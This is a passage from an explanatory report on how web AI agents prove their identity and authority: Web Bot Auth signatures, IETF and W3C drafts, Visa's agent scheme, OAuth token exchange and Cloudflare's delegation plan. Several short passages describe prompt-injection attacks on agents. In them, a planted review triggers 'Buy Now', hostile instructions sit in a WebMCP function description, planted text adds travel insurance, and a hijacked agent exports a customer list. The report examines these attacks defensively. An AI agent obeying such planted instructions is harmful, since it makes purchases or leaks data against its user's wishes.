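Sometimes the site can't fetch the key, for instance because the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as "unverified" rather than forged. They also warn sites not to infer anything from a missing signature, since most requests from both people and bots lack one.

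### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed those parts of the request. According to the draft, it doesn't show who is running the agent, whether they mean harm, or whether the agent has permission for what it requests.

A signature from a domain identifies a company only if the site already knows who owns the domain. For example, a site can trust a signature from chatgpt.com because it knows that OpenAI owns that domain. A criminal could register a similar-looking domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures.

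Even a genuine signature may not identify the company responsible for an agent. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other businesses run agents, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service. A site can tell that a request came through Amazon's service but not which customer sent it. Amazon plans to add separate keys for customers.

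A bad actor can also abandon an address once sites have blocked it and start again at a new one. The draft is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Blocking known bad addresses therefore achieves little. A list of trusted addresses is more useful, but a site then can't easily tell an honest newcomer from a bad actor who has just changed address.

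### Replayed signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse its signature until it expires. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but a company that filters traffic for the site can see it. If the signature covers only the site's domain, as in the example above, it works for any page and any action on that site. Someone could take a signature the agent made while reading a product page and attach it to an order. They would pass as the agent but would still need the user's login to get into the account.

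An agent can reduce this risk by signing more of the request. In August 2025, Willison found a signature from ChatGPT's agent that also covered the page's path and the type of request. It expired after an hour and included a nonce, a number meant to be used only once. A site can refuse any nonce it has seen before, but it has to record them all to do so. Rijo writes that Cloudflare doesn't do this and instead suggests that signatures expire after about a minute. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours.

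The basic signature also doesn't cover the body of a request, which holds a form's contents. Meunier and Major reason that most automated traffic only fetches pages. But web agents also submit forms, so a dishonest intermediary could change the delivery address on an order without invalidating the signature. A shop can prevent this by requiring the agent to sign a digest, a short code calculated from the form's contents.

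Operators should replace their keys from time to time, which the draft calls rotation. They publish the new key next to the old one, switch to it, and then remove the old one. Sites still recognise the agent because they identify it by its address, not its key.

If someone steals an agent's private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies, because the draft has no way to notify them. The draft's example directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so the thief could impersonate the agent for up to a day after the operator removes the key.

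Sites can also mistakenly let an attacker impersonate another company. Suppose an attacker signs a request with their own key but gives OpenAI's address. A site that already knows the key, and checks only that, would attribute the request to OpenAI. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the key and the address together.

### Not yet a standard

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began accepting signatures that July, before the IETF had agreed on a standard. At the IETF's July meeting, 120 people thought the IETF was the right place for the work and one did not. The IETF formed a working group on October 23. The group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), set April 2026 as the target for submitting a specification for approval.

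The agreement didn't last. Twelve days after the group formed, several participants at its Montreal meeting asked what problem it was trying to solve, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The chairs skipped the planned presentations of detailed proposals, and one chair, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

The group missed its April target and adopted the IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) on September 1, 2026. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the draft. Its version history starts that day with revision 00, which seems to be the only revision so far. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a lot before the IETF approves it, if it ever does.

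### Which agents sign, and who checks

OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests with the address chatgpt.com, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as verified and gives the location of its key directory.

Google is more cautious and signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the name its AI agents use, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. The signed requests use the address agent.bot.goog. In advice quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google also recommends that sites keep using IP addresses and user-agent strings while it introduces signatures.

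Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, but an operator has to register its key directory with Cloudflare before its traffic counts as verified. Rijo reports that Vercel, Shopify and the login company Stytch also support Web Bot Auth. A site owner can check signatures without these companies by using free add-ons for the Apache and Caddy web servers, though the draft lists both under an earlier version of the protocol.

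Signed traffic is still unusual. HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* describes ChatGPT's agent as one of the few automated clients that sign their traffic. Arkose similarly found that very few legitimate agent sessions had a verified identity.

It is harder for local agents to prove which company runs them. Their requests come from the user's own computer, so the operator would have to store a private key there, where someone could copy it, or have its servers sign each request. Giving every user a separate key would let sites track people, which Meunier and Major advise against. At the July 2025 meeting, Casey Gowrie of Vercel said he wasn't sure how to handle browsers driven by AI, but thought sites should probably verify the ones in data centres and treat those on people's computers much as they do today. Local agents, which have the best legal protection because the Comet ruling favours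 them, may therefore be the last to sign their requests.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Shops risk more when an agent pays than when it reads, because a customer may later dispute the charge. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay. Rijo says both payment schemes have the same foundation as Web Bot Auth.

In Visa's scheme, the company approves agents and makes their public keys available to shops. An approved agent signs its requests much as in Web Bot Auth, and the tag in the signature tells the shop whether the agent is browsing or paying. Each signature includes a nonce, so a shop that keeps track of nonces can refuse a copied one. The agent can also send signed information about the customer and the payment. (Whether the customer authorized this particular purchase is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

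Visa's approval process should make it harder for a bad actor to return after being blocked. A blocked crawler can return with just a new domain, but an operator that Visa has expelled would presumably have to get approved again under another name. The drawback is that a card company gets a say in which agents can shop.

### Why an honest operator might not sign

A signature makes it easier for a website to admit an agent, but also to block it. Given how Amazon treated Muse, other operators can't expect signing to help them much on Amazon.

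Whether signing pays depends on how well sites detect agents that don't sign. Suppose 30 shops care which agents visit them. Ten admit only agents that sign, and 20 refuse every agent they recognise. An agent that signs gets into 10 shops. If the shops recognise half of all unsigned agents, an agent that doesn't sign can expect to get into 15. More generally, let A be the number of shops that admit only signed agents, B the number that refuse all agents, and d the share of unsigned agents that shops recognise. Signing gets the agent into more shops if:

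d > B ÷ (A + B)

In this example, the shops would have to recognise more than two-thirds of unsigned agents. The figures are invented, but they may help explain why OpenAI signs. ChatGPT Agent was already easy to recognise without a signature, so OpenAI gave up little by signing. Perplexity would give up more by signing Comet's requests, because local agents are harder to detect.

HUMAN Security argues that sites have a reason to admit verified agents, because an AI system that can't read a site will recommend its competitors. This argument should be more persuasive to a small hotel than to Amazon, which has advertising income to protect.

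The US Congress could require operators to identify themselves. In September 2026, more than 300 media representatives lobbied for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. According to *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026), the bill would force anyone who visits a website with automated software to state their identity and purpose. Bailey and Vartanian accept that AI companies' crawlers are a real problem for newsrooms, but object that the bill would also hinder journalists. For a 2022 investigation, the Wall Street Journal used scraping to help analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior US officials. An agency that knew a reporter was collecting such records could block the reporter's software.

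In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) make a similar objection for the EFF. Such a law would probably mostly affect operators who already try to follow the rules, since someone testing stolen passwords is already breaking the law.

### Anonymous credentials

Some visits are useful only if the site doesn't know who is visiting. At the Montreal meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, using a bot to see the prices an anonymous shopper would get. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it.

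Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way for a bot to show that it has passed a check without revealing which bot it is:

1. The bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks the operator against a published policy, which might require it to be a registered company or to pay $100, and issues a signed endorsement.
2. When the bot first visits a site, it proves that it has a valid endorsement without showing the endorsement itself. This uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
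3. The site gives the bot a credential that allows a limited number of requests. The bot can't get extra credentials by proving the same thing again, because each proof contains a code that stays the same for that site and time period.
4. The bot uses the credential on later visits. The site can't link these visits to each other or to the operator.

The site can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't ban an individual bot or check what it did. If a bot misbehaves within its limit, the site can stop it only by blocking every bot from the same anchor. The anonymity is also incomplete, because the site may still recognise a bot by its IP address or fingerprint. Rescorla and Barnes caution that their draft hasn't yet had much security analysis.

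This suits price checkers and researchers better than shopping agents. An agent signed in to a customer's account has little anonymity to protect, and a shop has good reason to want to know which agent placed a suspicious order.

The IETF working group set aside 40 minutes for the draft of each idea on its July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026). It has since adopted the signature draft.

### Could large networks become gatekeepers?

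A Cloudflare employee co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, and the company checks signatures for its customers, decides which operators count as verified, and sells tools for charging crawlers. It could use this influence to disadvantage operators that it dislikes or that refuse to pay.

The draft itself gives Cloudflare no special position. Any operator can publish a key and any site can fetch it without going through a third party. The group's charter also requires it to avoid creating bottlenecks.

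But the draft leaves open who decides which addresses to trust. The owner of a small site won't research hundreds of unfamiliar operators and will probably use whatever list comes with their hosting or security service. An agent's access could then depend more on that list than on the protocol. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare acknowledged at the Montreal meeting that bots' reputations would build up over time, which could concentrate traffic in a few established bots.

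John Levine compared the problem to email, whose reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades. Anyone can run a mail server, but large providers' filters strongly influence whose messages arrive. Large providers could easily gain similar influence over signed web traffic.

Anonymous credentials wouldn't necessarily solve this. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors. They suggest that a large content network could run its own anchor. The network could then refuse to endorse an operator, but it couldn't single out that operator's bot on one customer's site unless it issued separate credentials for that site.

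### Archives and small tools

In June 2026, the EFF criticised the work of two IETF groups. One, AI Preferences, is developing a way for publishers to state in robots.txt that they don't want AI systems to use their content. The other is Web Bot Auth. The EFF supports that group's efforts to protect sites from bots that overload them, but calls its work on cryptographic identification "much more dangerous". It warns that sites could use this identification to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid, and it worries most about researchers, archivists and startups that can't afford licences.

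Web Bot Auth can't identify a bot that doesn't sign its requests, so the harm the EFF describes would come mainly from sites that refuse unsigned bots. The draft gives sites no grounds for refusing them, but it doesn't prevent it. Gillmor made a similar point in Montreal. He expected sites and the operators of hidden bots to keep trying to outwit each other whatever the group did, so Web Bot Auth would mostly give preferential access to operators with money.

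Sites already block archives without relying on signatures. More than 340 local news sites in the United States limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to a Nieman Lab count quoted by Techdirt. Larger publishers such as the New York Times have blocked it because they fear AI companies would take their stories from the archive. These publishers restrict the Internet Archive even though it is well known and well regarded. The EFF is therefore probably right that some sites would use better identification to refuse useful visitors, though sites can already refuse them without it.

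Signing could still help a small archive that is losing access because impostors use its name. The archive needs only a domain, some free software and someone to look after the keys, though getting onto the large networks' lists may take more work.

### Identity and intent

Alissa Cooper asked in Montreal whether sites care who a bot is or only how it behaves, and suggested that identity is a poor guide to behaviour. The BBC had asked first for stronger identification, but it also wanted to know whether a bot was collecting training data or answering one person's question, so that it could offer different licensing terms. A company's name may not show which, because one company may do both under the same name.

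The working group's charter excludes any vocabulary for describing a bot's intentions. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish a file describing who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect. A site could compare this description with what the agent does, and would know which address to block if the description was false. On the first visit, the site would still have to trust the operator's account of the agent's purpose.

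A signature also makes cloaked attacks easier, because a hostile site no longer has to guess which agent is visiting.

If the attack succeeds, the agent keeps signing its requests. When a planted review tricks the agent into clicking "Buy Now", the shop receives an order the user never wanted, with a valid signature from a company the shop trusts.

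## Can sites state what agents may do, and can agents show a user's authority?

To book a flight, an agent that has proved which company runs it still needs the airline's permission to use its site and the user's permission to make the purchase. Sites can now state their wishes about AI training and search, but they have hardly any standard way to tell an agent what it may do. A suitable standard for showing the user's authorization has existed since 2020, though few agents seem to use it.

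### The AI Preferences vocabulary

The IETF's AI Preferences group is writing a small set of terms that a site can use to allow or refuse particular uses of its content. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, their draft of August 19, define two:

- `train-ai` means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates text, images or other media.
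- `search` means using content in an application that mainly helps people find it. The results have to link to the original and may show excerpts, but not generated summaries.

Each term takes the value `y` or `n`. A site that accepts training but wants to stay out of search results would publish `train-ai=y, search=n`. Most publishers probably want the opposite, `train-ai=n, search=y`. A companion draft describes how to attach this line to content, including through robots.txt.

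Software that reads the line treats each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. For example, if a magazine allows training on its whole site but a photographer has attached a refusal to one picture, training on that picture is disallowed. The labels are case-sensitive, so a small typing mistake can cancel a refusal. A site that writes `Train-AI=n` has expressed no preference.

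Booking a flight fits neither term, since the agent isn't training a model or running a search engine. An airline therefore can't use the vocabulary to say that agents may compare fares but not buy tickets. Its preference about agents is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what software should do in that case. Robots.txt has a similar gap. It addresses crawlers but not agents that use a site as a person would, as one participant wrote in IETF's *Thank you and follow up*, a mailing-list thread from late 2025.

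The vocabulary doesn't force anyone to comply. Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism", and Flanagan (2026) notes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the group isn't trying to authenticate crawlers or check whether they complied. A refusal may still have legal effect in some places. In the EU, for example, `train-ai=n` might serve as the machine-readable notice that copyright owners need to give to opt out of data mining.

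### How the vocabulary shrank

The group started work in January 2025 and planned to finish by September. In September it held a last call, the final review before a draft leaves a working group, and several participants objected to the whole approach.

Their main objection, as IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains, was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Publishers care more about what happens to their content than about which software does it. Refusing "AI" is something like refusing the Python programming language. Translation and accessibility tools use AI, and search engines use it throughout, even to produce an ordinary list of links.

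At a meeting in Zürich, the group worked out a version based on purposes, with separate terms for training foundation models, showing AI output to users, and showing search results made up of links and exact excerpts. The output term would have come closest to covering agents, because an agent reads a page and tells its user what it found.

That version didn't last either. According to IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account that is not the official record, the proposal "fell apart under scrutiny". By March 2026 the group had removed the disputed terms for output and search to focus on a minimal core. The August draft brought search back but still marks that section as lacking consensus.

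Participants also worried that search engines might list a site only if it agreed to AI training. No vocabulary can prevent that. A publisher that depends on Google for readers will write `train-ai=n` only if it is confident that Google will keep sending them.

### Content Signals, RSL and WebMCP

Other groups have published formats without waiting for the IETF. In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which adds a line to robots.txt. Its three terms cover search, training, and feeding a page to a model to answer a question. The last of these, `ai-input`, covers part of what a web agent does when it reads a page, but not actions such as clicking "Buy".

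Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds prices and conditions. A publisher links from robots.txt to a licence file, which might allow search for free, require credit for AI answers and charge for training. The format can also work with a server that refuses any crawler without a licence. RSL deals with copying, so it would suit a magazine selling its archive better than an airline selling seats.

WebMCP comes closest to what an airline needs. Instead of listing what agents may not do, the site offers them functions they can use:

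1. The airline's page registers a function with the browser, such as `bookFlight`, with a description and a list of the information it needs.
2. The agent reads the description and fills in the flight number, date and passenger.
3. The page runs the function in the user's browser, where the user may already be signed in.
4. The page returns the result, such as a booking reference or an error.

An agent using such a function no longer has to work out what each button does. Galilee and colleagues point out that websites handle tasks like booking a table in different ways because their pages are designed for people to click through.

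Offering `bookFlight` is a fairly clear sign that the airline accepts bookings by agents. But an airline that doesn't offer it hasn't necessarily refused them, and an agent can still click through the ordinary page. The site writes the function's description, so a hostile site can put instructions to the agent there or make the function do something other than what the description says.

| Format | What the site expresses | Covers an agent that buys? | Status |
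|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preferences | Whether others may use content for training or search | No | IETF working draft, without consensus |
| Content Signals | The same, plus use as input to a model | Only the reading | Cloudflare's own format |
| RSL | Licence terms and prices for content | Only the reading | Industry specification |
| WebMCP | Functions that agents can call | Yes, if the site offers one | Proposal developed in a W3C community group, not a W3C standard |

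### What the site needs to know about the user

A site usually doesn't need to know everything about the person behind an agent. An airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket, but not to show its fares. A shop that receives an order needs to know that the account holder allowed it, and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, distinguishes an agent's identity from its authority. Knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether to allow it. An agent can sometimes show that it has authority without revealing who granted it, much as a cinema ticket lets in whoever holds it.

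Agents make the privacy problem worse because their instructions include users' reasons as well as their choices. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent passed on the whole request to prove that it was following instructions, the airline would learn all of these details, which it wouldn't learn from seeing the person browse its fares.

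Most current work on agent identity leaves out the user. The scope discussed at the IETF's *Web Bot Auth BoF* in July 2025 included agents that work for people, but only without identifying "a specific end user". This protects privacy but leaves open whether the user approved a purchase.

Sites have trouble telling an authorized agent from an abusive bot. According to a post on Agent Community, an agent has no way to tell a site that it has a particular user's permission to act for them. The extra checks that sites use for risky actions, such as sending a code to a phone, rely on a person being there to respond. An agent in a shared browser profile can also sign in with the wrong account. For example, it might use its user's work login to book a personal holiday.

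### One token, two names

Software usually gets limited access to an account through OAuth, a standard that lets an app read someone's calendar, for example, without their password. The app receives a token, a short piece of data that it sends with each request.

An ordinary OAuth token can make an agent look like its user. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of a hijacked agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The logs show only a real employee running an export they were allowed to run.

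An extension called token exchange, an IETF standard since January 2020, lets a token name both the user and the agent. For a flight booking, it could work like this:

1. The user signs in to the airline and allows the agent to book flights.
2. The agent sends the airline's authorization server evidence of that permission and of its own identity.
3. The server issues a new token that names both of them.
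4. The agent shows the token when it books, and the airline records who gave permission and who acted.

The token might contain these fields, with invented values.

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | `customer-4821` | The user who gave permission |
| `act` | `{"sub": "agent.example"}` | The agent acting for that user |
| `aud` | `airline.example` | The site that should accept the token |
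| `scope` | `book-flight` | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | `1796500000` | When the token expires, on the evening of December 5, 2026 |

The `scope` field is too coarse for most purchases, because `book-flight` allows both a $90 ticket and a $9,000 one. An OAuth standard published in 2023 lets a permission include details such as a maximum amount. But the airline and the agent's operator have to agree on what those details are called and what they mean, and there is no common format for flights.

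Delegation gets harder when an agent passes work to another agent. The token can keep the first agent's name behind the second's, but the 2020 standard treats earlier names as information only, so the site decides whether to allow a request based on the user and the current agent. Darinor calls this a delegation chain that nobody enforces yet.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a fuller credential, signed so that a site can verify it. It would describe the agent, state what the agent may do and in which circumstances, and include some information about the user. The paper also describes a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into exact rules. This would be convenient, but if a model misinterprets a phrase such as "nothing too expensive", the resulting rule won't match what the user wanted.

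### Cloudflare's plan for agents in the cloud

Cloudflare published its own plan for delegation on November 5, 2026. The plan, written by Bryan Becker, mainly covers personal agents that run on an operator's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Becker lists 14 problems that agents cause for sites, from disputed purchases to articles that no human visits.

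Becker's argument starts from what he calls the Intermediation Principle. Under this principle, a cloud agent stands between the user and the site, as a VPN does, and should not change their business relationship or anyone's security duties. A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold responsible a user who sends an agent, as if the user had come directly. The site should also be able to hold the agent and its operator responsible, because agents run continuously and do many things at once.

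Becker grades user identity on a four-level scale. This makes sense, because stopping one abusive visitor requires less information about the user's identity than issuing a ticket does.

The most practical part is a "hashed user ID", which lets a site act against one account behind an agent without knowing whose it is. When thousands of people use the same cloud agent and one of them tests stolen passwords, blocking the agent also blocks everyone else. Cloudflare had raised this problem earlier, using the example of honest users who only want to order pizza.

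How much privacy this gives depends on how the operator makes the code. If a user has the same code on every site, an airline and a clinic could compare their records and find that they share a customer. A separate code for each site prevents that. The operator also has to use a secret key to make the code, because if it were just a hash of the user's email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match.

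Becker claims that sites will no longer be able to refuse agents once most traffic comes from them. He may be right, but he doesn't say how much traffic comes from agents today or when they will become the majority. If about one visitor in 500 is an agent, as Packer found, most sites can still refuse them without losing much.

The Intermediation Principle could also help users more than Becker's controls suggest. If an agent should not change the relationship between a shop and its customer, a customer who is welcome in person has a reasonable claim to be welcome with an agent. But one of the three controls Cloudflare offered sites that week lets them block some agents on pages with advertisements. The other two show which agents visit and let a site act against a single user.

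Cloudflare sells these controls to sites, so it has a commercial interest here, and its list is mostly of problems that agents cause for sites. Becker also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take proposals to standards bodies, but didn't name its members, so it is hard to judge whether the coalition represents users or AI companies.

In a related project, Cloudflare is working with Google, Microsoft and Mozilla to develop PACT, a protocol for recognising legitimate traffic without tracking people (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge on a privacy-first anti-bot*). Cloudflare says the aim is to prove "behavior without proving identity" (quoted in PC Gamer, *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*). Search Engine Journal points out that PACT would also give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure that agents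 depend on.

### What the IETF and W3C have agreed

Agent identity came up repeatedly at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Two existing working groups, OAuth and WIMSE, held a joint session. WIMSE works on how programs prove their identity to each other across different systems. According to Flanagan, the groups discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If one copy of an agent were hijacked, a site that could identify only the software would have to block every copy.

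A third session, called AUDIT, was about how to trace what agents do with the authority people give them. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a working group.

Two separate proposals are called AAuth. In the one by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, each agent has its own cryptographic identity and can ask for access to a service without being registered there in advance. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, is for agents that talk to people by phone or text message, where the user can't easily open a login page. Both started as individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF.

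The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, is developing another standard, the Open Delegation & Identity Standard. It would link the person an agent represents, the authority the agent has, and the particular copy of the agent that is acting.

| Work | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Name user and agent in one token | IETF standard since 2020 |
| Web Bot Auth | Show where a request comes from | Draft adopted by a working group |
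| Both AAuth proposals | Give agents new ways to obtain permission | Proposed |
| AUDIT | Trace what agents do with their authority | Exploratory session |
| Open Delegation & Identity Standard | Link user, authority and agent | Proposed |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Bring delegation proposals to standards bodies | Coalition announced |

The W3C is at an even earlier stage. Le Hegaret writes in his paper for its October meeting that browsers and agents still have to work out how to handle consent, delegation, privacy and liability between them. He also warns that users may share too much with agents, and that the rules sites publish on their servers don't adequately control agents' requests. He proposes that the W3C write requirements for agents alongside requirements for users, and suggests work for its security and privacy groups. These are recommendations for discussion, and the W3C has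 not adopted them as standards.

### An agent books a flight

Suppose a user tells a cloud agent, "Book me a direct flight to Berlin on Friday for under $400, with no extras." The agent finds one for $320 on an airline's website.

| Question | What can express the answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent read the fares? | Content Signals, in part | A term for agents in AI Preferences |
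| May it book? | A WebMCP function, or the airline's terms | A standard way to say no |
| Which company runs it? | A Web Bot Auth signature | Anything about the user |
| Did the user allow the booking? | A token that names user and agent | An airline that issues such tokens |
| Did the user set a limit of $400? | Detailed OAuth permissions | A shared format for flights |
| May it pay with this card? | Visa's or Mastercard's agent scheme | Proof that the user read the fare rules |

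Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare is working on wallets for agents, with identity as an option. A wallet shows that the agent can pay, but not that its user wanted a particular purchase.

*Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital (Loosemore, 2026), recommends that a service make three checks before acting on an agent's request. The service should verify who sent the agent, check that the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and apply its own limits. If the fare rises to $430 before the agent pays, the second check fails. The airline should then refuse and give the reason, so the agent can go back to its user.

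The $400 limit doesn't stop everything the user wanted to rule out. If planted text leads the agent to add $60 of travel insurance, the total is $380 and the payment goes through. Preventing this would require a permission limited to one seat and nothing else, in a form the airline's software can check.

The user might also change their mind. The Decentralized Identity Foundation includes revocation among seven properties that a delegation should have. But if the user cancels the permission at two o'clock and the token expires at three, an airline that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the agent's bookings until three. The airline can avoid this by checking with the authorization server before each purchase. This adds a request, and if another company runs the server, that company learns when the user is buying something.

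Two of the foundation's other properties matter if the agent hands seat selection to a second agent. The first agent should be able to pass on part of its permission, so that the second can choose a seat but not buy a ticket. If the second agent picks a $45 seat by mistake, the records should show which party was responsible.

None of these checks helps if the agent runs in the user's own browser and doesn't declare itself. The airline then sees a signed-in customer buying a ticket, with no token to inspect. In such cases, Loosemore advises putting safeguards on the purchase, whoever seems to be making it. The airline could confirm unusual bookings with the customer, send a receipt straight away and allow time to cancel.
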